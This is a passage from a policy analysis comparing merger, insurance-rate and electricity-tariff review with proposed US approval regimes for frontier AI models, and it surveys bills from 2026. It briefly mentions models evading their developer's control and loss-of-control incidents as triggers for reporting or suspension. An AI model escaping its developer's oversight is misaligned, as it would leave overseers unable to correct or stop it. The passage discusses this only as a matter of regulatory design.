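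Because of these extensions and the months spent answering second requests, serious investigations last far longer than 60 days. The latest figures in Collins' notes, from the law firm Dechert, show that significant investigations ended an average of 9.9 months after the deal was announced. That average covers only nine cases and leaves out investigations that the agencies closed without a public statement. Frontier developers may replace a model within that time, so they would have good reason to refuse extensions.

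### The court case over the form

The agencies have had trouble getting more information at the start. In February 2025 they introduced a longer form, the first major overhaul since the 1970s. A federal judge in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026, and the agencies went back to the old form. Companies may still use the longer one.

The judge held that the FTC had not shown that the benefits of the new form reasonably outweighed its costs. FBT Gibbons' *HSR Process Reversion* (2026) gives an official estimate of $139.3 million in compliance costs. The court also objected that the FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026). The agencies maintain that the old form gives them too little information about modern mergers.

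The government appealed, but the appeals court has put the case on hold until 31 December while the agencies consider a new rule, according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. The FTC aims to propose one by the end of 2026. Mondaq expects it to take effect in early to mid-2028, so most companies will probably use the old form until then.

A new AI regulator could face the same problem. If it required a longer model report, a court might ask which past disaster the added information would have prevented, and the regulator might not have an example. Congress could reduce that risk by listing the required tests and documents in the statute.

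### How many deals get a closer look

Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. The agencies could have sent second requests in 1,944 of them. They opened an initial investigation in 189 of these (9.7%) and sent second requests in 41 (2.1%). The share investigated depends heavily on deal size.

| Value of the deal | Deals | Initial investigation | Second request |
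|---|---|---|---|
| $150–200 million | 286 | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 548 | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| $1–10 billion | 599 | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Over $10 billion | 19 | 52.6% | 21.1% |
| All | 1,944 | 9.7% | 2.1% |

Frontier model releases would probably resemble the largest mergers in that they would be few and each could have serious consequences. The body reviewing them should therefore expect to examine a large share of filings closely.

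The agencies took action against 18 mergers that year, including two that the companies did not have to report. They went to court over five and settled another five through formal orders. Companies restructured four of the other deals and abandoned four. Of the five court cases, one ended in an injunction, one in defeat for the agencies and two in settlements. The fifth, over a deal between the property websites Zillow and Redfin, is still awaiting trial.

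Much of the government's influence over mergers thus comes from the threat of a lawsuit. In Ohio, for example, FTC staff objected to a large hospital group's plan to buy a struggling rural hospital and urged the hospital to look harder for other buyers. The hospital joined a different group, and nobody went to court. Such outcomes are cheap and quick, but no judge tests the government's reasoning, and the public often doesn't see it. Akin Gump (2026), a law firm that tracks these cases, found that the agencies publicly explained only a fraction of the second-request investigations that ended in 2025.

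The agencies also choose which mergers not to challenge. A judge can reject a weak case but generally cannot force the government to sue when it has a strong one. In February 2026 the head of the DOJ's antitrust division, Gail Slater, left amid reports of clashes with the White House over merger enforcement and the division's independence. Court review would have given Anthropic some protection against an unjustified shutdown in June 2026, but it would not protect the public if officials decided not to sue a developer they favoured.

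### Expiry without approval

When the waiting period ends, the companies may close their deal, but they have no approval to rely on, which is the main legal difference from deemed approval. The HSR Act expressly provides that a failure to act does not prevent the government from challenging the merger at any time under any other law. The same applies if the agencies have investigated the deal and let it through.

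The FTC used this freedom against Facebook, now Meta. It let the company buy Instagram in 2012, then sued in 2020 to undo the purchase. Waiting made the case harder to win, because by the time a judge ruled in November 2025, people had many other ways to watch and share videos. He found that the FTC had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly.

State attorneys general, and businesses or customers that a merger threatens to injure, can also ask a federal court to block it. They are at a disadvantage because HSR filings are confidential. Washington and Colorado now require companies to send copies of certain filings to the state attorney general, and California will do so from 2027. These state laws add no waiting period, so a state that objects must also go to court.

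### Hosted models and published weights

How useful a later challenge to an AI model would be depends on how the developer releases it. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers use it over the internet. A court could order the developer to switch it off, which would be much easier than separating two companies that have merged their staff, factories and customer lists. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone after Lutnick's letter and restored it less than three weeks later.

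Withdrawing a model can't undo harm already done, such as a criminal using it to break into a hospital's network, and it cuts off businesses that depend on the model. A judge also needs time to hear evidence, so an AI law might need to allow short emergency orders while a case is pending. But a reviewer that misses a danger in the first 30 days can still limit the damage by seeking withdrawal later.

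If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run them. A court could fine the developer and order websites to delete their copies, but it could not recover copies on private computers. A completed merger is easier to reverse, because a judge can order the company to sell a business years later. For published weights, a lawsuit after the deadline would mainly punish the developer, so the waiting period would be the government's only real chance to prevent the release.

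Requiring the government to sue is therefore riskier when a developer publishes a model's weights than when it hosts the model. If the government loses its request for an injunction because the evidence is inconclusive, better evidence a month later may justify withdrawing a hosted model, but published weights cannot be recalled. A judge could consider this when weighing what each side stands to lose, but only if the reviewer noticed the problem and sued in time.

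US law is already stricter about many bank mergers, which are exempt from the HSR procedure but need an official's approval in advance. In September 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to treat some very small mergers as approved after as few as five business days, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Issues Proposal On Bank Merger Transactions* (2026). The Attorney General could still object on competition grounds.

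## Public objections to insurance and electricity rates

Two US laws on prices give outsiders a much larger part in the review than they have in US merger reviews, where filings are confidential and a customer who fears a merger has little evidence. Anyone can oppose an increase in California's home or car insurance rates, and the insurer may have to pay the objector's lawyers. Customers and rival companies can protest to a federal commission about changes in wholesale electricity prices. Under both laws, a new price can take effect if the regulator does not act, and an objector then needs to know whether a court will hear an appeal when the regulator has made no decision.

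### The two deadlines of Proposition 103

Proposition 103, which California voters adopted in November 1988, requires insurers to get the state insurance commissioner's approval before changing their rates for car, home or most kinds of business insurance. But the current section 1861.05 of the *California Insurance Code* (California Legislative Information) sets two deadlines, and an application normally counts as approved if the commissioner misses either.

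The shorter deadline is 60 days after the commissioner notifies the public. A consumer can request a hearing during the first 45 of those days. The commissioner must then hold one or explain the refusal in written findings, and either response stops the automatic approval. The commissioner must grant a timely request if the insurer wants an increase of more than 7% for personal insurance or 15% for commercial insurance. The commissioner can also order a hearing without a request.

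The longer deadline is 180 days after the department receives the application. The application is then approved automatically unless the commissioner has disapproved it after a hearing or there are "extraordinary circumstances". If a hearing has begun, for example, the commissioner has at least 60 days after the record closes to decide. A lawsuit over the application can also pause the 180-day period.

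If an application arrived on 1 March 2027 and public notice followed on 15 March, consumers could request a hearing until 29 April. Without a hearing, the rate would count as approved on 14 May. The review could last until 28 August at the latest.

Objectors sometimes petition for a hearing on the last day allowed. The California Department of Insurance's *Settlement Stipulation* in a car insurance case records public notice on 26 April 2024 and a petition on 10 June, the 45th day. The department's *Decision Denying Petitioner's Petition for Hearing* describes a home insurance case that spring in which the petition also arrived on the 45th day. The commissioner let the objector take part, then refused the hearing with written reasons.

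The insurer must prove that its new rate is justified. Since silence favours the insurer, this burden matters only if the commissioner actually decides.

Section 1861.10 lets "any person", known as an intervenor, take part in a rate case or challenge the commissioner's actions. The commissioner must award reasonable costs to an intervenor who represents consumers and makes a "substantial contribution" to the decision, and in a rate case the insurer pays. Until the rules changed in August 2026, a substantial contribution meant offering evidence or arguments distinct from those of the department's staff, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. An intervenor could qualify even if the commissioner refused a hearing.

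### One State Farm filing over two years

State Farm General wrote 20.7% of California's homeowners' premiums in 2023, according to the California Department of Insurance's *2 Party Stipulation to Interim Rate* (2025). On 27 June 2024 it applied to raise its main homeowners' rate by 30%. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog opposed the increase.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2024 | 0 | State Farm files |
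| 24 December 2024 | 180 | The outer deadline passes without a decision |
| 7 February 2025 | 225 | Two parties propose an interim increase |
| 14 March 2025 | 260 | The commissioner provisionally grants 21.8% and orders a hearing |
| 8–10 April 2025 | 285–287 | A judge hears evidence on the interim rate |
| 13 May 2025 | 320 | The commissioner adopts the judge's proposed order for 17% |
| 1 June 2025 | 339 | The 17% increase takes effect |
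| 6 March 2026 | 617 | All three parties settle and keep the 17% |
| By July 2026 | About two years | The commissioner approves the settlement |

No hearing had begun by 24 December 2024, so on an ordinary reading of the statute State Farm could have claimed its full 30% rate increase that day. It kept negotiating, presumably because it had waived the deadline.

State Farm requested an interim rate after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed a compromise on a call on 11 March, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Notice of Hearing* (2025). The parties did not agree to it, and three days later he ordered the hearing. Willkie's *California's Approval of Interim Rate Relief for State Farm* (2025) reports that the judge found "extraordinary financial distress" at the company, and that no insurer had previously obtained an interim rate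 as part of such an application. The order approving the rate also required State Farm to secure $400 million from its parent company (California Department of Insurance, 2025).

Consumer Watchdog objected unsuccessfully to an interim rate for State Farm, but it received a reasoned order that it could contest. The California Department of Insurance's *Order Adopting Proposed Decision Approving Interim Rate Stipulation* (2025) came with a notice of the time limits for reconsideration and judicial review.

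### What intervenors save and delay

Many reviews take longer than the statute allows. Legal Newsline's *'Rewarding delay:' CA insurance 'intervenor' collected big fees in '25* quotes a coalition of business groups, which calculated from the department's data that reviews averaged 256 days without an intervenor and 529 with one. We can't tell from these averages how many insurers waive the deadlines. But even the lower average is well above 180 days, so waivers, or withdrawals followed by new filings, must be common.

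Insurers have good reason to wait, because a commissioner who runs out of time can order a hearing, which takes months and in which the insurer bears the burden of proof. Companies add delaying amendments to their share offerings for a similar reason. In August 2024 the department tried to limit the wait. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State regulators will fast-track reviews of rate hikes sought by home insurers* (2024), a bulletin allowed two more 30-day extensions, after which the department would offer an estimated rate. An insurer that rejected the offer would keep waiting, 30 days at a time. For increases above 7%, intervenors who had petitioned for a hearing would also have to consent to the estimated rate.

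Industry groups blame intervenors for much of the delay. The 273-day difference between the two averages overstates the intervenors' effect, because they tend to choose large, complicated filings that would take longer anyway.

The claimed savings have the same weakness. Consumer Watchdog (2026) calculates that from 2022 to 2025, the commissioner approved 94% of the homeowners' insurance increases requested by insurers when nobody intervened, and 68% when the group did. For car insurance, the figures were 88% and 65%. If the group picks the most inflated requests, the department's staff might have cut many of them without its help. An insurer that expects an objection can also request more than it needs, which makes the reduction look larger.

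Consumer Watchdog claims to have saved consumers more than $7 billion and has received more than $15 million in fees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California judge says she was fired after objecting to settlements with insurers* (2026). The California Department of Insurance credits its own experts with $6.6 billion in savings from 2019 to 2025 in *Commissioner Lara's landmark transparency and accountability reforms now in effect* (2026). The two totals may include some of the same reductions. Consumer Watchdog counts the State Farm settlement as a saving of $530 million compared with the original requests, while the department stresses that the group supported a 17% increase and might still bill policyholders for its work.

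Even if only 1% of the group's claimed savings were real, that would be $70 million, several times its fees. This comparison leaves out the cost of delay, which could be much larger than the fees if insurers respond by leaving the state. Neither side has measured that cost separately.

The strongest complaint about the fees is that one organisation gets nearly all of them. Consumer Watchdog, whose founder Harvey Rosenfield wrote Proposition 103, received 97% of the fees the department awarded in 2025, according to the American Property Casualty Insurance Association's *"Consumer Watchdog" Raked In $1.4 Million+ in State Fees in 2025* (2026). The association represents insurers, but the percentage comes from the department's data.

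### Settlements and new rules for objectors

Objectors have a right to a hearing, but their cases have often ended in private negotiation. Kristin Rosi, formerly the chief administrative law judge at the California Department of Insurance, sued in September 2026, alleging that officials had dismissed her for objecting to this practice. She argues that Proposition 103 requires a public hearing for large increases and that the department settled cases without a judge's approval, the Los Angeles Times reports. Rex Frazier, who leads an insurers' trade group, replies that a large increase doesn't automatically trigger a hearing.

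The statute supports Frazier on that narrow point, since someone has to request the hearing. It supports Rosi better where a consumer did request one in time, although it doesn't address what happens if that consumer then settles. Rosenfield told the newspaper that his group had protested the lack of hearings for more than two decades, but could only accept the practice or not take part.

New rules on intervenors, which took effect on 11 August 2026, require objectors who want payment to disclose their funding and possible conflicts of interest. A coalition of 32 organisations had opposed an earlier draft, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Thirty-two Groups Urge Insurance Commissioner to Withdraw Proposed Intervenor Regulations* (2026). The coalition feared that the draft would end challenges to increases below 7% and let the commissioner deny payment afterwards because he disagreed with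 an intervenor's analysis. More than half of the savings that Consumer Watchdog claims came from requests below 7%, and insurers have an obvious reason to stay below that figure. In 2026 the department itself cut a 6.9% request from Farmers Insurance to about 1.5%.

In October Lara added an optional review before the formal filing. The department may publish its first estimate of a suitable rate, and the insurer can accept it or send more evidence. Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026) reports that intervenors keep their rights in the formal stage that follows. Balber (2026), in *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates*, objects for Consumer Watchdog that such rules would have blocked $2.6 billion in past savings. Her estimate comes from an interested party, but the worry behind it is reasonable,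 because once the department and the insurer have publicly agreed on a figure, an objector has to change the department's mind as well as defeat the insurer's case. Developers of frontier models would benefit in much the same way if they discussed drafts with a reviewer for months and reached an agreement before anyone else saw the filing.

The California Supreme Court will decide whether consumers can sue insurers over approved rates, according to Rosenfield (2026) in *California Supreme Court to Decide Whether Insurers Can Hide Illegal Overcharges*. A law on frontier models should specify in advance how much protection from lawsuits an approval gives, particularly when the approval results from silence.

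### Federal electricity tariffs

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity prices. Section 205 of the Federal Power Act requires a utility to give FERC and the public 60 days' notice before it changes a rate. FERC's rules normally allow 21 days for protests. A protest alone doesn't make its author a party to the case, so anyone who may want to appeal must also intervene.

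FERC can accept the rate, reject it or order a hearing. During a hearing it can suspend the rate for up to five months. The rate then takes effect even if the hearing hasn't finished, but FERC can make the utility refund any part of an increase that turns out to be unjustified. A utility that filed on 1 March 2027 could charge the new rate from about the end of April, or from about the end of September after a full suspension.

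California's interim increase for State Farm also let the insurer charge the higher rate first and refund customers later if necessary. A reviewer of AI documentation could similarly suspend a release during review, but a refund cannot undo the harm from a cyberattack carried out with a released model.

The utility has to prove that a rate increase is just and reasonable. If the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission doesn't act in time, the increase takes effect. Customers can still file a complaint under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, but the burden of proof is then on them, not the utility, and they must show that the rate is unlawful.

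### Rates that took effect because commissioners disagreed

FERC has five seats. When one is empty or a commissioner is recused, the others can split two to two, and a tied vote neither accepts nor rejects a rate.

New England's grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available in a later year. Its 2014 auction for these payments set a total cost of about $3 billion, roughly three times the previous year's. The advocacy group Public Citizen and Connecticut officials suspected that the owner of a large plant had driven up the price by withdrawing it. The four sitting commissioners split evenly on the filing, so the results took effect when the notice period ran out.

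In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a challenge to electricity rates on which the regulator's commissioners had deadlocked. The Federal Power Act let parties appeal against an order, and the judges held that a deadlock was not an order. They recognised that this might be unfair but left the remedy to Congress. Customers had to pay the rates even though no majority of commissioners had found them lawful, and no court examined whether the objection was right.

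Congress changed the Act in October 2018. Under the new section 205(g), if the 60 days expire because of a two-to-two split or because too few commissioners are in office to vote, the law treats the inaction as an order accepting the rate. Each commissioner must explain his or her view in writing. An objector can ask for a rehearing and can go to court if the commissioners still cannot decide after 30 days.

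The amendment faced an important test after PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, filed a change to its capacity market in July 2021. The change narrowed a rule that set minimum bids for some state-subsidized power plants. The commissioners split again, and the change took effect that September. The utility regulators of Pennsylvania and Ohio and groups representing power producers challenged it in court.

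The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the change in December 2023, in *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC*. It applied the same deferential standard it applies to ordinary orders and treated the commissioners' statements as part of the record. It found that the two commissioners who favoured the change had given adequate reasons and evidence. Unlike Public Citizen, the challengers received a ruling on the substance of their objections.

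This solution is awkward because the court was in effect reviewing the case for a decision that half the commission had rejected, and the two commissioners who opposed the change had also given reasons. The utility's burden of proof mattered little, since the change took effect even though the utility had not persuaded a majority. A law could instead treat a tied vote as a refusal. The applicant would then have a reason to appeal, and the court could use the reviewers' statements in the same way.

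### Who could object to a frontier model

A law could let anyone comment on an AI filing, as California does for insurance, but going to court is harder. Federal judges require a concrete injury, which is why the doctors in the mifepristone case failed, and any injury from an unreleased model is still a prediction. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and others who feared government surveillance couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that it was "certainly impending". A person who fears that criminals will use a new model to attack a hospital could easily fail for the same reason.

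Congress can't remove that constitutional requirement, but an agency isn't a court and can hear objections from people who couldn't sue. Hospitals, banks and power companies with vulnerable systems would have a better chance in court than the general public. Executive Order 14409 gives none of them an enforceable right.

Few members of the public could assess a safety case without paid experts. California's test of a substantial contribution would be a good way to decide whose fees the developer pays. The developer would pay an outside group that noticed the missing cyber test in the imagined filing while the analyst's memo sat in a queue, but not a group that merely repeated the staff's findings. Preferably, a judge and not the reviewer should award the fees, because the dispute over Lara's rules shows how a reviewer could use payment to discourage critics.

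### Access to confidential evidence

California's Section 1861.07 gives objectors access to all information that insurers file under Proposition 103 by opening it to public inspection. California Attorney's Fees' *Intervenor Obtaining Substantial Contribution Into Insurance Rate Making Process* describes a 2021 appeal ruling that awarded about $650,000 to an intervenor that had stopped an insurer from sealing records.

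That would be reckless for a model report that describes a way to make a biological weapon. FERC's rules offer a better starting point. A company that files confidential material must attach a proposed protective agreement, and a participant who signs it can normally get the full document within five days. FERC has separate, stricter rules for details that could help someone attack the grid.

For frontier models, objectors' experts could read test methods and results under a confidentiality agreement, while the most dangerous details stayed with officials and a few cleared specialists. The specialists could answer written questions, such as whether the developer had tried a named type of attack. This would give objectors more access than Anderljung and colleagues would allow, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, and suing the person who broke the agreement would not make the information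 secret again.

### Objections from competitors

A rival has a reason to object to a new model, since it could benefit from even a few weeks' delay. The power producers in the PJM case also had a commercial interest, because some would earn more if subsidised plants found it harder to compete. But excluding competitors altogether would be a mistake, because a rival may be the only outsider with enough expertise to find a real fault.

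California makes companies that object to a rival's rates cover their own costs. Its older rules, in a copy from Consumer Watchdog, let a party that represents a company regulated by the insurance commissioner take part but not claim costs. California has also required disclosure of funders since August, which would help to expose a rival that acts through an advocacy group. Neither measure would deter a large AI developer, because legal fees are trivial for a company of that size.

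It matters whether an objection can cause a delay by itself. In California, a timely request can force a hearing on a large insurance rate increase, whatever the quality of the objection. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), someone protesting an electricity rate can only try to persuade the commissioners to suspend it for a limited time. FERC's rule is safer for frontier AI. Objectors should have to identify a specific gap or error in the filing and support it with evidence, and the reviewer should decide quickly whether it justifies a delay.

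Objections also have to arrive early enough for the regulator to consider them. Objectors have 21 days at FERC, which leaves the commissioners 39, and 45 days in California, which leaves the department only 15. If a 30-day AI review were divided in the same proportions as FERC's, outsiders would have about ten days and the reviewer about twenty. Ten days is very little time to study a safety case, but experts could start preparing sooner if the developer had to announce the filing in advance.

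### Putting a deemed approval in writing

A deemed approval without a record would leave the objector in the same position as Public Citizen in 2016, with no order for a court to review. Section 205(g) is a useful model, but it covers only deadlocks and missing quorums. A similar rule would not help if a full panel of AI reviewers let the deadline pass because the analyst's memo never reached them. A statute should therefore treat every deemed approval as an order that a court can review, whatever the reason the reviewers did not act.

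The court also needs a written record. The law could require each responsible official to state, by the deadline, which documents the office had examined, which tests it had repeated and which doubts remained. The file should include staff memos and outside objections, with dangerous details under seal. In the imagined case, the judge would then find the analyst's warning about the cyber test and no answer to it, which is much stronger evidence of an unlawful approval than silence alone.

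An overstretched office might fill in these statements mechanically. The statute could address that by letting a court send a filing back solely because a statement is missing or empty. It would also have to specify whether the developer must suspend the model in the meantime. A judge could decide that case by case for a hosted model, but for published weights the objector would need a hearing before the release.

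## The bills of 2026 in Congress

Most of the plans for frontier AI in Congress would let a developer release a model on its own judgement and give officials some way to step in. The exception is an outline by Representative Pramila Jayapal, which would require federal approval before the release of a high-risk system. Under the other plans, silence from officials would have no legal effect. By contrast, electricity law has since 2018 treated a deadlock among regulators as an order that objectors can appeal.

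Congress had passed none of these plans by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act in the House and a July bill by Senator Mark Warner exist as full texts. Only press and law-firm reports describe the drafts by a group of senators and by Anthropic, so their details are less certain.

### Warner's access periods

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Warner introduced in July, would require companies to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would receive the model's weights and the software needed to run it. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists the bill as S. 5061.

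The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, and covers capabilities that endanger public health as well as national security. It would therefore cover biological risks, which the benchmark in Executive Order 14409 leaves out. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the Commerce Department would determine which capabilities meet the definition. Experts from AI companies would sit on the board but could not vote on matters that directly benefit their employers.

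The NSA would offer "voluntary security guidance" but could not block a release. After 21 days, the company could sell the model even if the NSA had found a serious danger or had not finished testing. The company would not have to prove that the model was safe.

A company that skipped the access period would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, with no stated maximum. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and grant access. The fine would run while the model was available without the NSA's guidance, but the NSA would have no deadline for issuing it. A company that gave access late and kept selling the model could therefore owe money until the NSA issued guidance.

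The July bill would let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, try frontier models against their own systems in an NSA test facility before public release. An operator that found a weakness could repair it but would have no right to delay the launch.

Warner's later Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would lengthen the access period to at least 45 days and grant access to an AI Safety Board. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objects that it gives officials too much power. How strong his objection is depends on what the Board may do when that period ends, which is unclear. If the Board can only advise, the developer must wait but still decides whether to release. If the Board can stop the release by objecting, the bill would create either deemed approval or something stricter.

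Forty-five days is nearly a third of the time between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 and its release of GPT-6.2, so the longer wait would be a real burden on a developer even if the Board never objected.

### Verifiers and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

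Much of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would extend the state laws nationwide, requiring safety frameworks, yearly audits and registration only from larger developers. As in the states, no official would have to approve a release. The bill is stricter than California's SB 53 on incidents, because developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have been a reportable incident under the bill.

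For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill goes beyond the state laws. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike the Illinois auditors, these verifiers would also judge whether the developer's framework is good enough. The bill defines a framework as good enough if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No accepted way to make that comparison exists, so each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence.

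The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate over the wording first. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. No report would have to come before a release, so a developer could launch a model the day after one report, and the next might not come for almost six months unless the department ordered a special assessment.

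Verifiers could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But unlike the accountants in a share offering, they would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. The immunity should help attract small testing organisations, but it would also remove one reason for them to be thorough.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, and treats the risk as imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might well insist on a reading closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

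The Secretary would normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time. A provisional order would then take effect immediately and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings.

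Here official delay would help the developer. If the provisional order lapsed before the Secretary had decided on the hearing, the model would return to the market. The Secretary could not then issue a final order, and could repeat the provisional one only if the facts had materially changed.

Developers would have limited access to the courts. Except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales to an order that no judge ever reviewed. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge could overturn the order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary.

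The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision seems to respond to the letter that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, but it might not have prevented that letter. The department relied on export-control law, so it could argue that it had acted on different grounds.

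### The two drafts that rely on a judge

Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill in the Senate. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* traces it to one that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill based on unnamed sources. As reported there, the bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

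In September the senators had still not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The reported terms do not cover how long a review could last or what would happen if the reviewer did not respond.

Anthropic's draft bill would make the government go to court instead. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the bill among lawmakers, after Politico obtained a copy. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

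Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would assess companies and models periodically and report any such danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. As in merger law, the judge would resolve doubt in the company's favour, and the model would stay available until the ruling.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. His comparison fits the reported terms. Both proposals use the same thresholds for deaths and damage, but the House bill would let the Secretary issue an order first and defend it later.

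Anthropic would have benefited from its own draft in June, when the Commerce Department shut down its best models without showing a judge any evidence. The draft's reported ban on action by other federal agencies also appears broader than the one in the House bill, because it isn't limited to actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. But a judge would protect Anthropic's competitors and customers equally well. The more serious objection is to the threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. The government would therefore have to convince a judge that a model was about to do something unprecedented.

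### Jayapal's charters

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, published an outline of a National AI Charter Act on 1 October. It would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). She has not introduced a bill, although some reports call the outline one.

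The outline would require both a licence for the company and approval for the product. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a new federal authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, while Congress would have to approve larger ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could also order an emergency shutdown.

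The developer would bear the burden of proof, and if no decision were made, both the model and a company without a charter would stay off the market. Every leading frontier developer is worth far more than $1 billion, so its right to operate could depend on whether both chambers held a vote. Congress has not passed any law on frontier AI, so this is a considerable risk for a company that has done nothing wrong.

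Broadband Breakfast's detailed account mentions no deadline for approving a model and no appeal against a refusal. It also points out that the outline doesn't define "AI company". A later bill could fill these gaps.

### A failed test that the report leaves out

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June 2027. In April, its staff run a test and find that the model's safeguards don't stop it from breaking into a power company's control system. The developer leaves the result out of its model report. This is worse than the earlier case, in which nobody had run the missing test. The table assumes each plan is in full force.

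| Plan | Who could notice | Who must act, and when | The developer meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bills | The NSA from 11 May, or the AI Safety Board from 17 April | Nobody under the July bill; unclear for the Board | May release on 1 June under the July bill |
| FRONTIER Act | The verifier, at an assessment | The verifier has 72 hours to alert Commerce if the risk is imminent; Commerce has no deadline | May sell the model until an order arrives |
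| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Undecided | The government may block the release; no reported deadline | Could sue over a block |
| Anthropic's draft | An evaluator, at a periodic assessment | The evaluator has 72 hours; Commerce must then go to court | May sell the model until a judge stops it |
| Jayapal's outline | Government testers before release | The government must approve; no reported deadline | Must wait |

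An official who only read the report would probably miss the problem, because the report omits the April result. The NSA would have the model but not necessarily the developer's records, so it would have to think of the same test and repeat it. The verifier in the FRONTIER Act would have access to unredacted records and staff, so it could find the result without any technical skill if someone had written it down.

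If the verifier finds the result on 1 July and concludes that the risk is imminent, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce by 4 July. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 6 July, the developer must stop at once and has until 16 July to request a hearing. If it uses all ten days, the decision is due by 15 August. The order lapses on 20 August unless a final one replaces it. By 6 July the model will have been on sale for five weeks, which may be long enough for criminals to use it.

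If the verifier thinks the risk is serious but not imminent, the model stays on sale while the developer and the verifier exchange reports. The developer still faces a penalty for knowingly giving a false impression of its test results. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day the violation continues, so it could reach $30 million by the end of June, far above California's maximum. That might deter an ordinary company, but a very large developer could earn more from an early launch.

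Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator could find the same result, and the department would need enough evidence to satisfy a judge. The concealed test would be good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but it might not prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

The government testers in Jayapal's bill would have the best chance of stopping the release in time, because the developer would have to wait for them. But they would still need to run the right test, and a competitor that had reported everything honestly would face the same delay.

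### State laws and the gains for large developers

The Senate draft, Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would all preempt, or override, some state laws. As introduced, the House bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. The bill would probably also stop California from adopting the independent testing that Newsom's experts recommended in November.

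The largest developers would gain most from preemption, since they would answer to one set of rules instead of several. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* gives a better reason for preemption than convenience. It argues that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50, so protection should not depend on where a person lives. Opponents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the June draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" because it blocked state laws.

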